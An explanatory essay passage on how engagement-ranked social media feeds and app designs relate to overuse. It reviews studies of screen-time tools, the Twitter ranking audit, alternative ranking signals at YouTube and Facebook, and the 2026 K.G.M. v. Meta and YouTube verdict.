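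The option to turn back may matter more than the wait. *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024) reports that this option reduced use more than any other ingredient tested in the earlier study. Perhaps many people open Instagram without having decided to, and only need to be asked whether they want to. That would fit the model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in which the impulsive self takes the next item without any decision, better than it would fit a model in which people weigh a tempting video too heavily.

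Haliburton and colleagues studied records covering an average of 13.4 weeks from 1,039 people who already used one sec. More than 80 per cent of the openings it interrupted were of social media apps, most often Instagram. People decided not to open the app a third of the time. Over time, they tried to open the apps less often but became more likely to continue when they did.

This could mean that they had stopped opening apps by reflex and now had a reason each time, as several of them said. It could also mean that the prompt had stopped working. One user said that after a couple of months the wait had become just another step in getting into Instagram. The records can't show which explanation is right, because they count openings rather than minutes and there was no comparison group. They also cover only people who still had one sec on their phones, and the app's developer co-wrote both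 studies.

People often lose interest in such tools. About 27 per cent of one sec users took at least one break of two days or more, most often starting on a Friday, and their attempts to open apps increased in the hours before a break. *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts* (Peña-Albert, Ingram and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent loss of users across the field. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports a randomised trial of Wellspent, an app that combines self-set limits with full-screen reminders. People who used it spent less time on the apps that troubled them most, but neither their problematic social media use nor their confidence in their own control improved significantly.

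### Other people, newer apps and the role of ranking

The 31 per cent figure may not hold for people other than those who took part in 2020. The participants were younger than American adults in general, and 67 per cent had a college degree, compared with 30 per cent of the adult population. Adjusting for such differences makes the estimate larger, but it can't correct for whatever makes a person answer an advert and let researchers monitor their phone for months.

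The pandemic seems to be a fairly minor concern. Some 88 per cent of participants said it had increased their phone use, but they wanted to cut down by about as much as they recalled wanting to in 2019, and the effect of the limits changed little as lockdowns eased. A more serious concern is that participants had help setting their limits. Allcott and colleagues asked them how much they would ideally use each app, then encouraged them to set a limit to match. The researchers expect that offering limits without this help would have achieved less. Only 5 per cent of survey respondents were already using an app to restrict their phone use, so most people who would like a limit evidently don't look for one.

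Nobody under 18 took part. Participants under 30 responded much like the rest, but teenagers may be more prone to forming habits and less aware of them. Limits they set themselves may also suit them badly, since many haven't yet worked out how much social media they want to use.

Social media has changed since 2020. TikTok was not among the six apps, and those apps have since added many short videos chosen by recommender systems. If short videos are harder to stop watching, self-control problems probably account for more use today. Better recommendations may also have made more of that use worthwhile, and we can't tell from the experiment which has happened.

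Even for 2020, the Phone Dashboard data don't show how much of the overuse was due to AI, because they measure time spent in whole apps. Facebook, for example, combines a ranked feed with messages, groups and notifications, and people also use it because their friends are there. A time limit blocks the feed along with everything else. Users of the app one sec had the same problem, and one of them complained that messages arrive in the app they were trying to avoid.

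Some of the results suggest that ranking explains only part of the unwanted use. After Facebook, participants set their tightest limits on web browsers, which people use for much besides ranked feeds. They also wanted to spend less time on messaging, which depends little on recommender systems. And they reported about as much trouble with exercise, saving and unhealthy food as with their phones. But they set their third-tightest limits on YouTube, which already used machine learning to choose its recommendations in 2020. Ranking might explain anywhere from very little to most of the 48 minutes.

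The 2026 brief suggests calling a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would rather not have it when choosing in advance, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. Both kinds raise viewing time, but they should have opposite effects on the limits people set for the next day. A company could switch on a new ranking system for half its users and see whether they tighten or relax their limits. Outside researchers can rarely do that, but they can change only the order of posts and ask people which version they prefer.

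## Twitter's feed compared with what users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the posts that 806 American users were about to see on Twitter (now X) and asked the users whether they wanted to see them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) reports that Twitter's ranking produced a feed with angrier and more partisan posts than a plain list of the latest ones. Users liked the ranked posts very slightly more overall, but they liked the ranked political posts less than the political posts in the plain list.

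### Two feeds for the same person

Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts in their ranked feed while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten latest posts from the accounts the person followed. On average, two or three posts were in both sets. Participants then read all of the posts in random order and judged how each author felt, how the post made them feel and whether it was political. For political posts, they also judged which way the post leaned and whether it was hostile to the other side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

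A feed may be full of angry posts because the software favours them or because the user follows angry people. Earlier studies found that angry posts get more engagement, but they couldn't separate these explanations. The audit compared two sets of posts for the same user, who followed the same accounts in both cases, so a preference for angry authors would affect both sets. The difference between them comes from how Twitter selected the posts.

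The researchers also asked users about each post, because they might still have preferred the angriest posts but had no way to request them.

However, accounts that post all day take up a disproportionate share of the latest posts, so those posts are not a neutral sample. Reuters appeared 532 times among the latest posts and only 14 times among the ranked ones. The ranked posts may therefore be angrier partly because the ranking removed news agencies, and not only because it added outrage.

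### Angrier posts, and slightly more welcome ones

Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses and method of analysis in advance. They express the effects in standard deviations, which measure how much the latest-post feeds differed from one user to another. Compared with the latest posts, ranked posts expressed more anger (+0.47), were more partisan (+0.24) and showed more anger or hostility from one political side towards the other, whichever side the reader was on (+0.24). They also made readers feel worse about the political side they don't support (−0.17).

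Twenty-six per cent of ranked posts expressed at least slight anger, compared with 18 per cent of the latest posts. Among political posts, the shares were 62 and 52 per cent. The researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, label the posts and got similar results, so the findings don't depend only on how participants read the posts.

Participants reported more of every emotion in the survey after reading the ranked posts: anger (+0.27), anxiety (+0.12), sadness (+0.09) and happiness (+0.12). The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, since Twitter wants its users to return.

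What users said they wanted depended on the kind of post:

| | Ranked posts | Latest posts |
|---|---|---|
| All posts: wanted | 65% | 63% |
| All posts: unwanted | 13% | 13% |
| Political posts: wanted | 56% | 60% |
| Political posts: unwanted | 22% | 16% |

Users' stated preference for the ranked posts was 0.06 standard deviations higher than for the latest posts overall, but 0.18 lower for political posts. Both feeds had about as many political posts, so users must have liked the ranking's other choices somewhat better than the latest posts. Milli and colleagues conclude that the ranking "does not cater to users' stated preferences", which is too strong for the feed as a whole. But Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform when it ranks their feed, so anyone who took time spent as a sign of what users wanted would have missed the problem with political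 posts.

Users may have disliked the political posts for their views as much as for their angry tone. For left-leaning users, who made up 77 per cent of the participants, the ranking doubled the share of political posts from the right, from 8 to 16 per cent. If they objected to the views, the ranking was showing them something they didn't want but might have benefited from, which is different from exploiting an impulse.

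Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared 1,387 times among the ranked posts and 151 times among the latest posts. During the study, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had changed its code to boost his posts, which Musk denied. If the report was right, the feed showed some posts because Musk wanted them there, not because of what users clicked on. The audit measured Twitter's feed as it was that month, which may differ from a feed ranked by engagement alone.

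### A feed built from users' answers

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that followed users' stated preferences. They took the roughly 20 posts each person had rated, scored a "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and a "no" as −1, and kept the ten with the highest scores. In one version they broke ties at random, and in another they ranked posts that showed partisan hostility below others with the same score. They did not preregister this analysis. The table shows how each feed differed from the latest posts, in standard deviations.

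| | Twitter's ranking | Users' answers, random ties | Users' answers, hostile posts lose ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Partisan hostility | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's feeling about the out-group | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |

When ties were broken at random, the feed based on what users said they wanted was much calmer than Twitter's but still slightly angrier than a feed of the latest posts, so people were willing to see some anger. It was less hostile than Twitter's mainly because it had fewer posts attacking the reader's own side; attacks on the other side were about as common in both. It also had fewer posts from the other side, so a feed like this could reinforce what people already believe.

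The second version avoided much of this problem. Participants said yes to nearly two-thirds of the posts, or about 11 out of 18 once duplicates are removed, so a typical user had approved more posts than the feed had room for. The researchers could leave out hostile posts without showing people anything they wanted less. This version also didn't increase the share of posts from the reader's own side.

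Any feed built from people's answers will do well when judged by those same answers. A real platform would have to predict the answers for posts nobody has rated yet. It would also choose from far more than 20 posts, and might find civil posts from the other side that users would welcome.

### Learning from hurried choices

If a ranking algorithm learns from what people do without thinking, its rankings should differ more from their considered goals when they act faster. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity* by studying prejudice, which tends to be stronger in snap decisions.

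In a simplified version of their model, a post worth *u* to the user counts as *u*(1 − *b*) if its author belongs to another group, and the bias *b* is larger when the user chooses quickly. Suppose *b* is 0.1 for slow choices and 0.3 for quick ones. An outsider's post worth 10 counts as 9 in a slow choice, so the user picks it over a post worth 8 from their own group. In a quick choice it counts as only 7, so the user picks the other post. Software that learns from quick choices will therefore rank the outsider's post below the other one, even though the user would value it more on reflection.

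The researchers asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of recommendations by strangers. They had randomly assigned the strangers names that suggested race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty. Hurried participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender's name suggested someone from their own group. For the others, the difference was 1.4 points and the evidence for it was weaker.

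Agan and colleagues then trained one ranking system on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. The system trained on hurried choices put films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, and the other system put them about one place higher. Ranking can magnify a small bias. If one film has a 21 per cent chance of being chosen and another has 18 per cent, people will choose the second film nearly as often as the first, but software that sorts by predicted chance will always rank the second film lower.

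A second experiment, with 753 white men, is less convincing. The software trained on hurried choices again showed the larger bias, at 3.3 places compared with 1.9. But the men showed no significant bias in either condition, and their estimated bias was slightly smaller when they were rushed. The researchers see this as a sign that software can reveal biases too small to detect in people's choices. A sceptic could reply that hurrying had no visible effect on the men, so it is unclear what the software learned from it.

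Agan and colleagues also audited two Facebook systems. One orders posts in the News Feed, where people mostly react quickly, and the other suggests new friends, a choice people say they think about more. They asked 662 American users to rate how much they wanted to see each post from a person among the first 60 posts in their News Feed. Posts by people of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher than equally wanted posts by people of other races, though users did not favour their own race in their ratings. An audit of 200 users in India, which compared Hindus and Muslims, found a similar gap of 1.11 places.

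The researchers found no detectable bias in friend suggestions in either country. That fits their theory, but the two systems differ in other ways, and the researchers asked different questions about each. For friend suggestions, they asked users how familiar the person was, which isn't quite the same as asking whether users wanted to see them.

On Facebook, the ranking favoured people's own group more than their stated preferences did. The Twitter audit found the reverse for politics, since ranking posts by users' answers removed posts from the other side. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate. People who choose more slowly may be less prejudiced about race without being more open to opposing views.

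### Changing the feed for real users

An audit can't show what happens to people who use a different feed for weeks. During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranking to a feed with the latest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. But Milli and colleagues report that the switch had no significant effect on how users felt about the opposing party, measured between two weeks and three months after the experiment began.

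People who want to cut down might welcome the reduction in time, but a feed can lose people's attention either because it has fewer things that keep them there against their wishes or because the things they came for are harder to find. A latest-first feed removes the ranking but doesn't rank posts by people's considered goals. Guess and colleagues also found that it contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, though less uncivil content on Facebook.

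*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effects of switching between X's ranked feed and its latest-first feed depend on the direction of the switch. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to use one of the two feeds for seven weeks. They compared people who switched with people who kept the feed they already had.

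Switching to the ranked feed increased people's reported engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12. Switching away from it had no significant effect on either. The ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after leaving it, which may explain the asymmetry. Neither switch significantly affected well-being or affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and the other one.

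The result complicates the Twitter audit, which treated the accounts people follow as a deliberate choice. If the ranking influenced that choice, it had already affected which latest posts people saw, and the audit may have understated the ranking's influence. However, a change in political views isn't evidence of a self-control problem, because people can be persuaded by something they were glad to read.

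A more targeted experiment did change how people felt about the other party. During the 2024 presidential campaign, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. For ten days, they moved such posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 participants. Unlike switching to a chronological feed, this left most of the feed's other qualities unchanged, which may be why it had an effect when the broader experiments did not.

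X has changed its ranking since the audit. In April 2023, the software predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a post and staying on it for at least two minutes. The version that X published in May 2026 predicts fifteen and, according to X, no longer uses hand-written rules. The score is still a weighted sum of predicted reactions, so the feed could favour posts that people react to but don't want. But the models, weights and posts have changed, so the size of the effects in 2023 is a poor guide to their size today.

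### Whether a survey answer is a considered goal

People may give polite answers to surveys. Someone who enjoys reading insults might not admit it, especially in a survey that also asks whether each post is hostile. If so, Twitter's ranking reflected what users wanted better than their survey answers did.

The answers in the Twitter audit don't look especially polite, though. Participants were willing to keep posts attacking the other side but mostly rejected attacks on their own. In the Facebook audit, Agan and colleagues didn't tell participants the study was about race, and when they asked 50 of them to guess its purpose, none mentioned race. To hide a bias, participants would also have had to keep track of their ratings for each group over dozens of posts.

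The participants in the Twitter audit were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they may have tired while answering questions about 20 posts in a row. None of this explains why they rejected more of the ranking's political posts, because they rated both sets together in random order.

A bigger limitation is that the survey asked about single posts. A person can want each of ten posts and still wish they had gone to bed instead of reading them. Someone else might find a post about a war upsetting, say they don't want it, and still want to be well informed. The audit shows that people's reactions were a poor guide to which political posts they wanted, but it doesn't show whether a feed of wanted posts would help them spend their evenings as they had planned.

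## Ranking by something other than engagement

Real platforms have to make money, unlike the feed that Milli and colleagues simulated. YouTube and Facebook have still changed what they rank by, and company posts and leaked documents give some idea of the results.

### From clicks to stars on YouTube

Until 2012, YouTube's software ranked videos mainly by whether people would click on them. In a 2021 post about its recommendations, YouTube gives the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. They click on a thumbnail that seems to show match footage, but the video is of a person in a bedroom talking about the match, and so is the next one. Each video still gets a click, so ranking by clicks rewards misleading thumbnails.

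YouTube added watch time to its ranking in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent. The long-run effect is less clear. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that more users kept coming back, but the YouTube post it cites gives no figure for this. The review grew out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants, most from large platforms, and also draws on leaked documents.

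Watch time is still a form of engagement, and it goes up when people stay up too late watching. In the YouTube post, the engineer Cristos Goodrow admits that he has sat up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore started asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars. Most viewers don't answer, so a model trained on the answers predicts the ratings the others would have given.

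Suppose people watch one video for 20 minutes and another for 10, and the first has a 30 per cent chance of earning four or five stars while the second has an 80 per cent chance. The first ranks higher by watch time, but the second ranks higher by expected valued watch time (minutes watched multiplied by the chance of a high rating), with 8 minutes to the first's 6.

The measure works only if people are willing to give low marks. Several people at the workshop said it was hard to get any answer other than four or five on a five-point scale. If nearly every video gets four stars, valued watch time is almost the same as total watch time. YouTube tried to avoid this problem in one survey by offering mostly superlatives, with answers ranging from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

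YouTube also sometimes overrules its viewers. Some people may say they are very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat, but YouTube demotes them because trained evaluators judge them misleading. Cunningham and colleagues use the word *quality* for this kind of score, which is the same for every viewer. Demoting flat-earth videos may be good for the public, but it follows the evaluators' judgement rather than the viewer's considered goals.

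Improving quality can reduce use of a platform at first and increase it later. In 2015, YouTube began to demote sensational, tabloid-style videos. According to Cunningham and colleagues, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a group that still had the old ranking. Platforms typically test a change for only a week or two before deciding whether to launch it, and a test that short would probably have shown only the drop in watch time.

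YouTube now tells creators on a help page that its algorithm aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". In a 2025 interview reported by Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, YouTube's Todd Beaupré said the company tries to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do. On the help page, YouTube lists survey responses along with searches, likes, shares and comments, but doesn't say how much weight the survey responses carry.

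### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018, Facebook changed its feed to favour posts likely to start exchanges between people over posts they would only look at. It called these exchanges "meaningful social interactions". The new measure was still engagement. The software had to predict comments and shares, and people also comment on posts that infuriate them.

Facebook compared users of the new ranking with a group it had kept on the old one. The number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction was 0.5 per cent higher with the new ranking. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months. By 2021, Facebook had stopped using the likelihood that people would comment on or share a political post as a reason to promote it.

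A null result for well-being doesn't prove that the ranking had no effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large ranking changes usually move broad measures like this by less than 0.05 standard deviations, a difference that is hard to detect. They also point out that an average change of 1 per cent across all users could be a 10 per cent change for a tenth of them.

Facebook has also used surveys. In a 15-day test in 2020, it ranked political posts partly by whether it expected users to call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. But in 2026, Meta still described the Instagram feed largely in terms of predicted reactions and viewing time.

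### Inferring value from return visits

Surveys reach few people, so some researchers look for better evidence in behaviour. *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), by Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta, proposes judging a session by whether the user comes back. It borrows the two selves from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model, and assumes that both moreish and valuable content bring people back, but that the pull of moreish content fades sooner.

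In their model, every past session raises the rate at which the user opens the app. With the settings they used in most of their simulations, a session that ended a time *s* ago adds

4*m*e^(−4*s*) + *v*e^(−*s*)

where *m* is the number of extra visits the session will eventually cause through its moreishness, and *v* the number it will cause through its value. Suppose both are 0.2 and time is in days. Right after the session, moreishness adds 0.8 to the rate and value adds 0.2. A day later, moreishness adds only about 0.015 and value still adds 0.074, five times as much.

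This difference in timing lets the software separate the two. If a user tends to return within hours of watching celebrity clips, but over the next several days after watching ski lessons, the software infers that the clips are moreish and the lessons valuable. It builds one profile of what the user finds moreish and another of what the user values, then ranks only by the second. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, only one pair of profiles fits the pattern of visits. The proof requires the two effects to fade at different speeds, and it assumes that what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before. Real feeds often violate this assumption because they adapt to earlier visits.

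Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users who behaved exactly as the model assumes. It recovered both profiles, and ranking by value gave these users about twice as much utility as ranking by engagement when moreish and valuable content were even slightly at odds. One test used about a million sessions from a single user. Someone who opens an app ten times a day would need 280 years to produce that many. A platform could pool the data of similar users, as the researchers suggest, but the profiles would then be less personal.

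A more serious problem is that impulses may not fade quickly. The habits in the *Digital Addiction* experiment lasted for weeks, and this software would count such a habit as lasting value. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out long-term addictive behaviour, and that people may keep returning without meeting their long-term goals. They still expect return visits to be a better guide than clicks for users as a whole, which is plausible if most people eventually leave a service that doesn't benefit them.

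### Why retention is not a considered goal

The industry calls it *retention* when users keep coming back. Retention is a long-term measure for the company, but it doesn't show whether users are getting what they want in the long term. People return out of habit or because their friends are there, and they may open an app without having decided to.

Retention can also fall because a service has worked. Someone who watches cooking videos until they can cook may stop watching, and a person who sets a daily limit and sticks to it will visit less. A company that ranks by retention would treat both as failures.

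*PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2023) is a system for increasing long-term engagement by getting users to look at more items per visit and to visit more often. Either result is hard to trace to a single recommendation, so *PrefRec* uses a version of feedback training. A "teacher" compares two records of user behaviour and picks the better one. A reward model then learns to score individual recommendations so that the record the teacher picked has the higher total, and the recommender system learns to make recommendations that score well.

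Xue and colleagues call this learning from "human preferences", but the preferences are the teacher's, not the users'. The teacher favours records in which use increases, on the theory that this means people are satisfied. In the tests, the teacher was a short program that compared each session with the same user's average. If someone normally makes 10 requests for new videos in a session, a session of 30 scores 3 and a session of 9 scores 0. A session that keeps someone up until one in the morning can therefore score higher than one that ends in time for bed.

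Xue and colleagues tested the system on the records of about 100,000 users of a short-video platform, without showing anyone new recommendations. It scored 21 per cent higher than the best competing method on session length and 55 per cent higher on frequency of visits. The system may well be better at bringing people back, but the researchers had no data on how many wanted to come back more often.

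### Combining ratings with choices

In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck describe a method that uses ratings as well as behaviour. They assume that each item has a lasting value to the user, which they call enrichment, and a pull unrelated to that value, which they call temptation. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it afterwards, but enrichment counts for more in the rating, when people have had time to think.

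Suppose enrichment makes up a quarter of the score that decides what a person chooses and three-quarters of the score that decides how they rate it. These weights are typical of the researchers' simulations, but the values for the three videos below are invented.

| Video | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture on language models | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
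| Popular science show | 6 | 5 | 5.25 | 5.75 |
| Cat video | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

The viewer picks the cat video but would rate the lecture highest. If the software has both scores and the weights, it can calculate the enrichment. For the lecture, it subtracts the choice score from three times the rating score and divides the result by two, which gives 8. In practice, the software has to estimate the weights as well.

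Recommending the lecture may still be a mistake, because the benefit of a recommendation depends on whether people follow it and on what they would do otherwise. One of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. They finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

If the viewer's alternative is online gambling, with a choice score of 5 and an enrichment of 0, the software should offer the science show. The show's choice score is 5.25, so the viewer watches it and gains 6 in enrichment. The lecture scores only 3.5, so a viewer offered it would gamble instead. If the alternative is studying for an exam, with the same choice score but an enrichment of 9, the software should offer the lecture, because the student will turn it down and study. A company that sells advertising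 has little reason to recommend a video it expects the viewer to turn down.

For the same reason, offering more choices can harm the viewer. If the software adds the cat video to a page with the science show, the viewer watches the cat video instead and gains 2 rather than 6.

A platform rarely has the information it needs to compare an item with what the user would otherwise do. The researchers suggest brief surveys about how people spend their time elsewhere. They also think the method suits YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch, better than social feeds, where people have usually taken in a post before they can decide to skip it.

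They tested the method on 1,000 simulated users, where it gave more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. They then used data from MovieLens, a site with millions of film ratings. The data doesn't include which films people had been offered and turned down, so they simulated those choices. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. They describe the result as proof that the method works for "real items by real users". The ratings came from real people, but the method never recommended films to them.

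### Recommending what people would ideally read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) made recommendations to people. They first asked 898 participants how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each of 52 news articles, then used the answers to train one model to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones.

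A new group of 6,488 people then looked at 42 of the articles and said how likely they were to read each one now or save it for later. From these answers, the models predicted which of the ten remaining articles each person would actually most want to read and which they would ideally most want to read. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive one of these two articles or one picked at random. The models were more likely to recommend personal finance tips when predicting ideal preferences, and a celebrity paternity scandal when predicting actual ones.

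Participants could choose to read their recommendation or a random article from the ten. They had to read the recommended one whatever they chose, so that the researchers could compare everyone's reactions. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. All ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
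| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The ideal articles did worse on clicks and enjoyment and better on everything else in the table. These advantages also held among people who had chosen to read them. But 60 per cent of the people offered one would have preferred a random article, as *Recommendation and Temptation* would predict for a recommendation with high enrichment and little pull.

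The effects would probably be smaller on a real platform, since the researchers picked the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal preferences for them differed so much. People who have just said they ought to read about personal finance may also feel obliged to say it did them good. The experiment compares two kinds of stated preference, and each person read only one article, so we don't know whether anyone's finances improved or they would have come back the next day. It is still the best evidence of the three that software can learn what people want on reflection and give it to them, because nobody has tested the other two methods on users who could ignore them.

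### What a platform would give up

Predicting survey answers is harder than the YouTube post suggests. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If users want half of all posts, and the software sorts posts into a better half and a worse half with that accuracy, users will want about 60 per cent of the posts in the better half and 40 per cent of those in the worse half. That is better than chance, and platforms with more data might do better still, but the software would often be wrong about individual posts.

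Companies can also choose survey questions that produce the answers they want. According to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. This gave it a more acceptable reason to demote misinformation. Someone may think a post is good for the world and still not want to see it.

Platforms could instead let people set up their own feeds, but most report that only a few per cent of users use any control other than following accounts. A 2021 Meta document reports that 0.72 per cent of users hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35 per cent kept them hidden when that was the default.

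Ranking by something other than engagement can substantially reduce how much people use a platform. In the 2020 experiment with latest-first feeds, time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. Twitter users kept on a latest-first feed for years saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day. These feeds dropped the ranking altogether, so a feed ranked by survey answers should lose less. The ideal articles in Khambatta and colleagues' study got 23 per cent fewer clicks than the others, but people said they would pay 19 per cent more for the service. That might suit a company that sells subscriptions, but it is bad for one that depends on advertising.

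The best evidence that a platform can gain by giving up some engagement comes from Facebook, which removed some of the quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. The most important were the measures against clickbait and pages that exist to show adverts. After a month, these users were more active than others on most metrics and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years, they were less active. Several platforms at the workshop also said that at least one of their models of survey answers was associated with better long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

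Clickbait, however, is an easy case because it disappoints people as soon as they open it, so a platform that removes it is likely to keep them longer. A well-made series that keeps someone up until one in the morning may be excellent by any quality score and bring that person back the next night, so the company doesn't have the same reason to help them get to bed. Even with clickbait, the benefit of removing it can take a long time to appear. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms usually set their teams' targets over six to twelve months. A team judged on that schedule might never see a benefit that takes two years to appear.

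## Court cases and laws on addictive design

A company has little financial reason to change a feed that keeps people up too late. American families, school districts and state governments have tried to give companies a reason by suing them, and several governments have written or proposed rules. The lawsuits and rules target *addictive design*, the legal and political term for features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and timed notifications that critics blame for compulsive use.

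The first of the American lawsuits to reach a jury ended in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026. Jurors found that Instagram's owner, Meta, and YouTube's owner, Google, had negligently harmed a 20-year-old woman, and awarded her $6 million. Both companies have appealed.

### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The woman, identified in court papers as K.G.M., began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, according to *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (Michigan Public, 2026) says she joined Instagram at 11. Both ages are below Instagram's minimum of 13. She testified that she ran to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had, withdrew from friends and family, and developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance.

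Her lawyers blamed the design of the apps. According to the think tank R Street's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*, they argued that infinite scroll removes natural stopping points, autoplay starts the next video without a new decision from the user, and recommender systems keep selecting material to hold the user's attention. They also blamed notifications and beauty filters, and compared the result to a digital casino. Autoplay in particular comes close to what Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan call moreishness, because the user gets another item without deciding to take it.

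The jury decided claims of negligence and failure to warn, not product liability, although news reports often describe the apps as defective products. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had thrown out the product liability claims in 2023, as she recounts in a later ruling, *Defendants' Motion to Strike Third-Party Misconduct and Online Challenge Allegations* (2024). According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, her reason was that social media platforms are not products. A maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took care, but K.G.M. had to show that the companies had been careless, so what their executives knew mattered a great deal.

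### Why the lawyers argued from design

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what their users post. If K.G.M. had sued over particular photos or videos that made her feel ugly, she would almost certainly have lost.

Section 230 doesn't cover everything a website does. Kuhl's 2024 ruling cites a case in which attackers used a modelling website to find a woman they went on to rape. The website wasn't liable for hosting her profile, but it could be liable for failing to warn her if it already knew about the attackers, because a warning would not have required it to remove anyone's post. By the same reasoning, Kuhl refused to let the social media plaintiffs base a negligence claim on the companies' failure to remove images of child sexual abuse. A company can therefore face a lawsuit over autoplay even when it is protected from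 one over much more harmful material that it hosts.

Meta argued that infinite scroll had merely led K.G.M. to content, so her complaint was really about the content. The Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) rejected this argument in a November 2025 order. Kuhl wrote that a feature could itself be a cause of harm even if it worked by keeping someone looking at harmful posts. K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll itself harmed her, and Kuhl left it to the jury to decide whether that was true. At the trial, jurors were told to disregard the content K.G.M. had seen.

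The companies also relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts as expression, much like a newspaper editor's choices. Kuhl replied that endless scrolling is different because it affects how people use a platform regardless of what the posts are about.

Critics consider this a trick. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*, from the conservative think tank AEI, objects that the lawyers got around both protections by treating a service that conveys speech as a badly designed product. The critics have a point, because people wouldn't scroll for hours without the content. But if a design harms people by keeping them looking at content for longer, the design is still a cause of the harm, and the company can't blame the content for all of it.

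Kuhl's distinction works best for features that would do the same thing with any content. Autoplay, for example, starts the next video whether it is a chemistry lecture or a prank. The distinction works less well for ranking, because the effect of ranking depends entirely on which post comes next. If the appeal courts uphold the verdict but treat ranking as protected speech, companies might have to add stopping points to a feed but still be free to fill it with whatever users find hardest to resist.

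This also limits what we can learn about AI from the case. Infinite scroll and autoplay don't need machine learning, and a jury that had to ignore content could hardly judge whether software had learned to exploit a girl's weaknesses. The trial was mainly about features that remove the pause before the next item and companies that profit when people stay on their platforms.

### What the jury saw

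The jury saw evidence of Meta's aims in the company's own documents. One from 2018 read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." Another reported that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back. Michigan Public's report on the verdict gives the comparison as competing apps, while its earlier report, *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026), gives it as older users. The earlier report also describes documents with goals for increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram.

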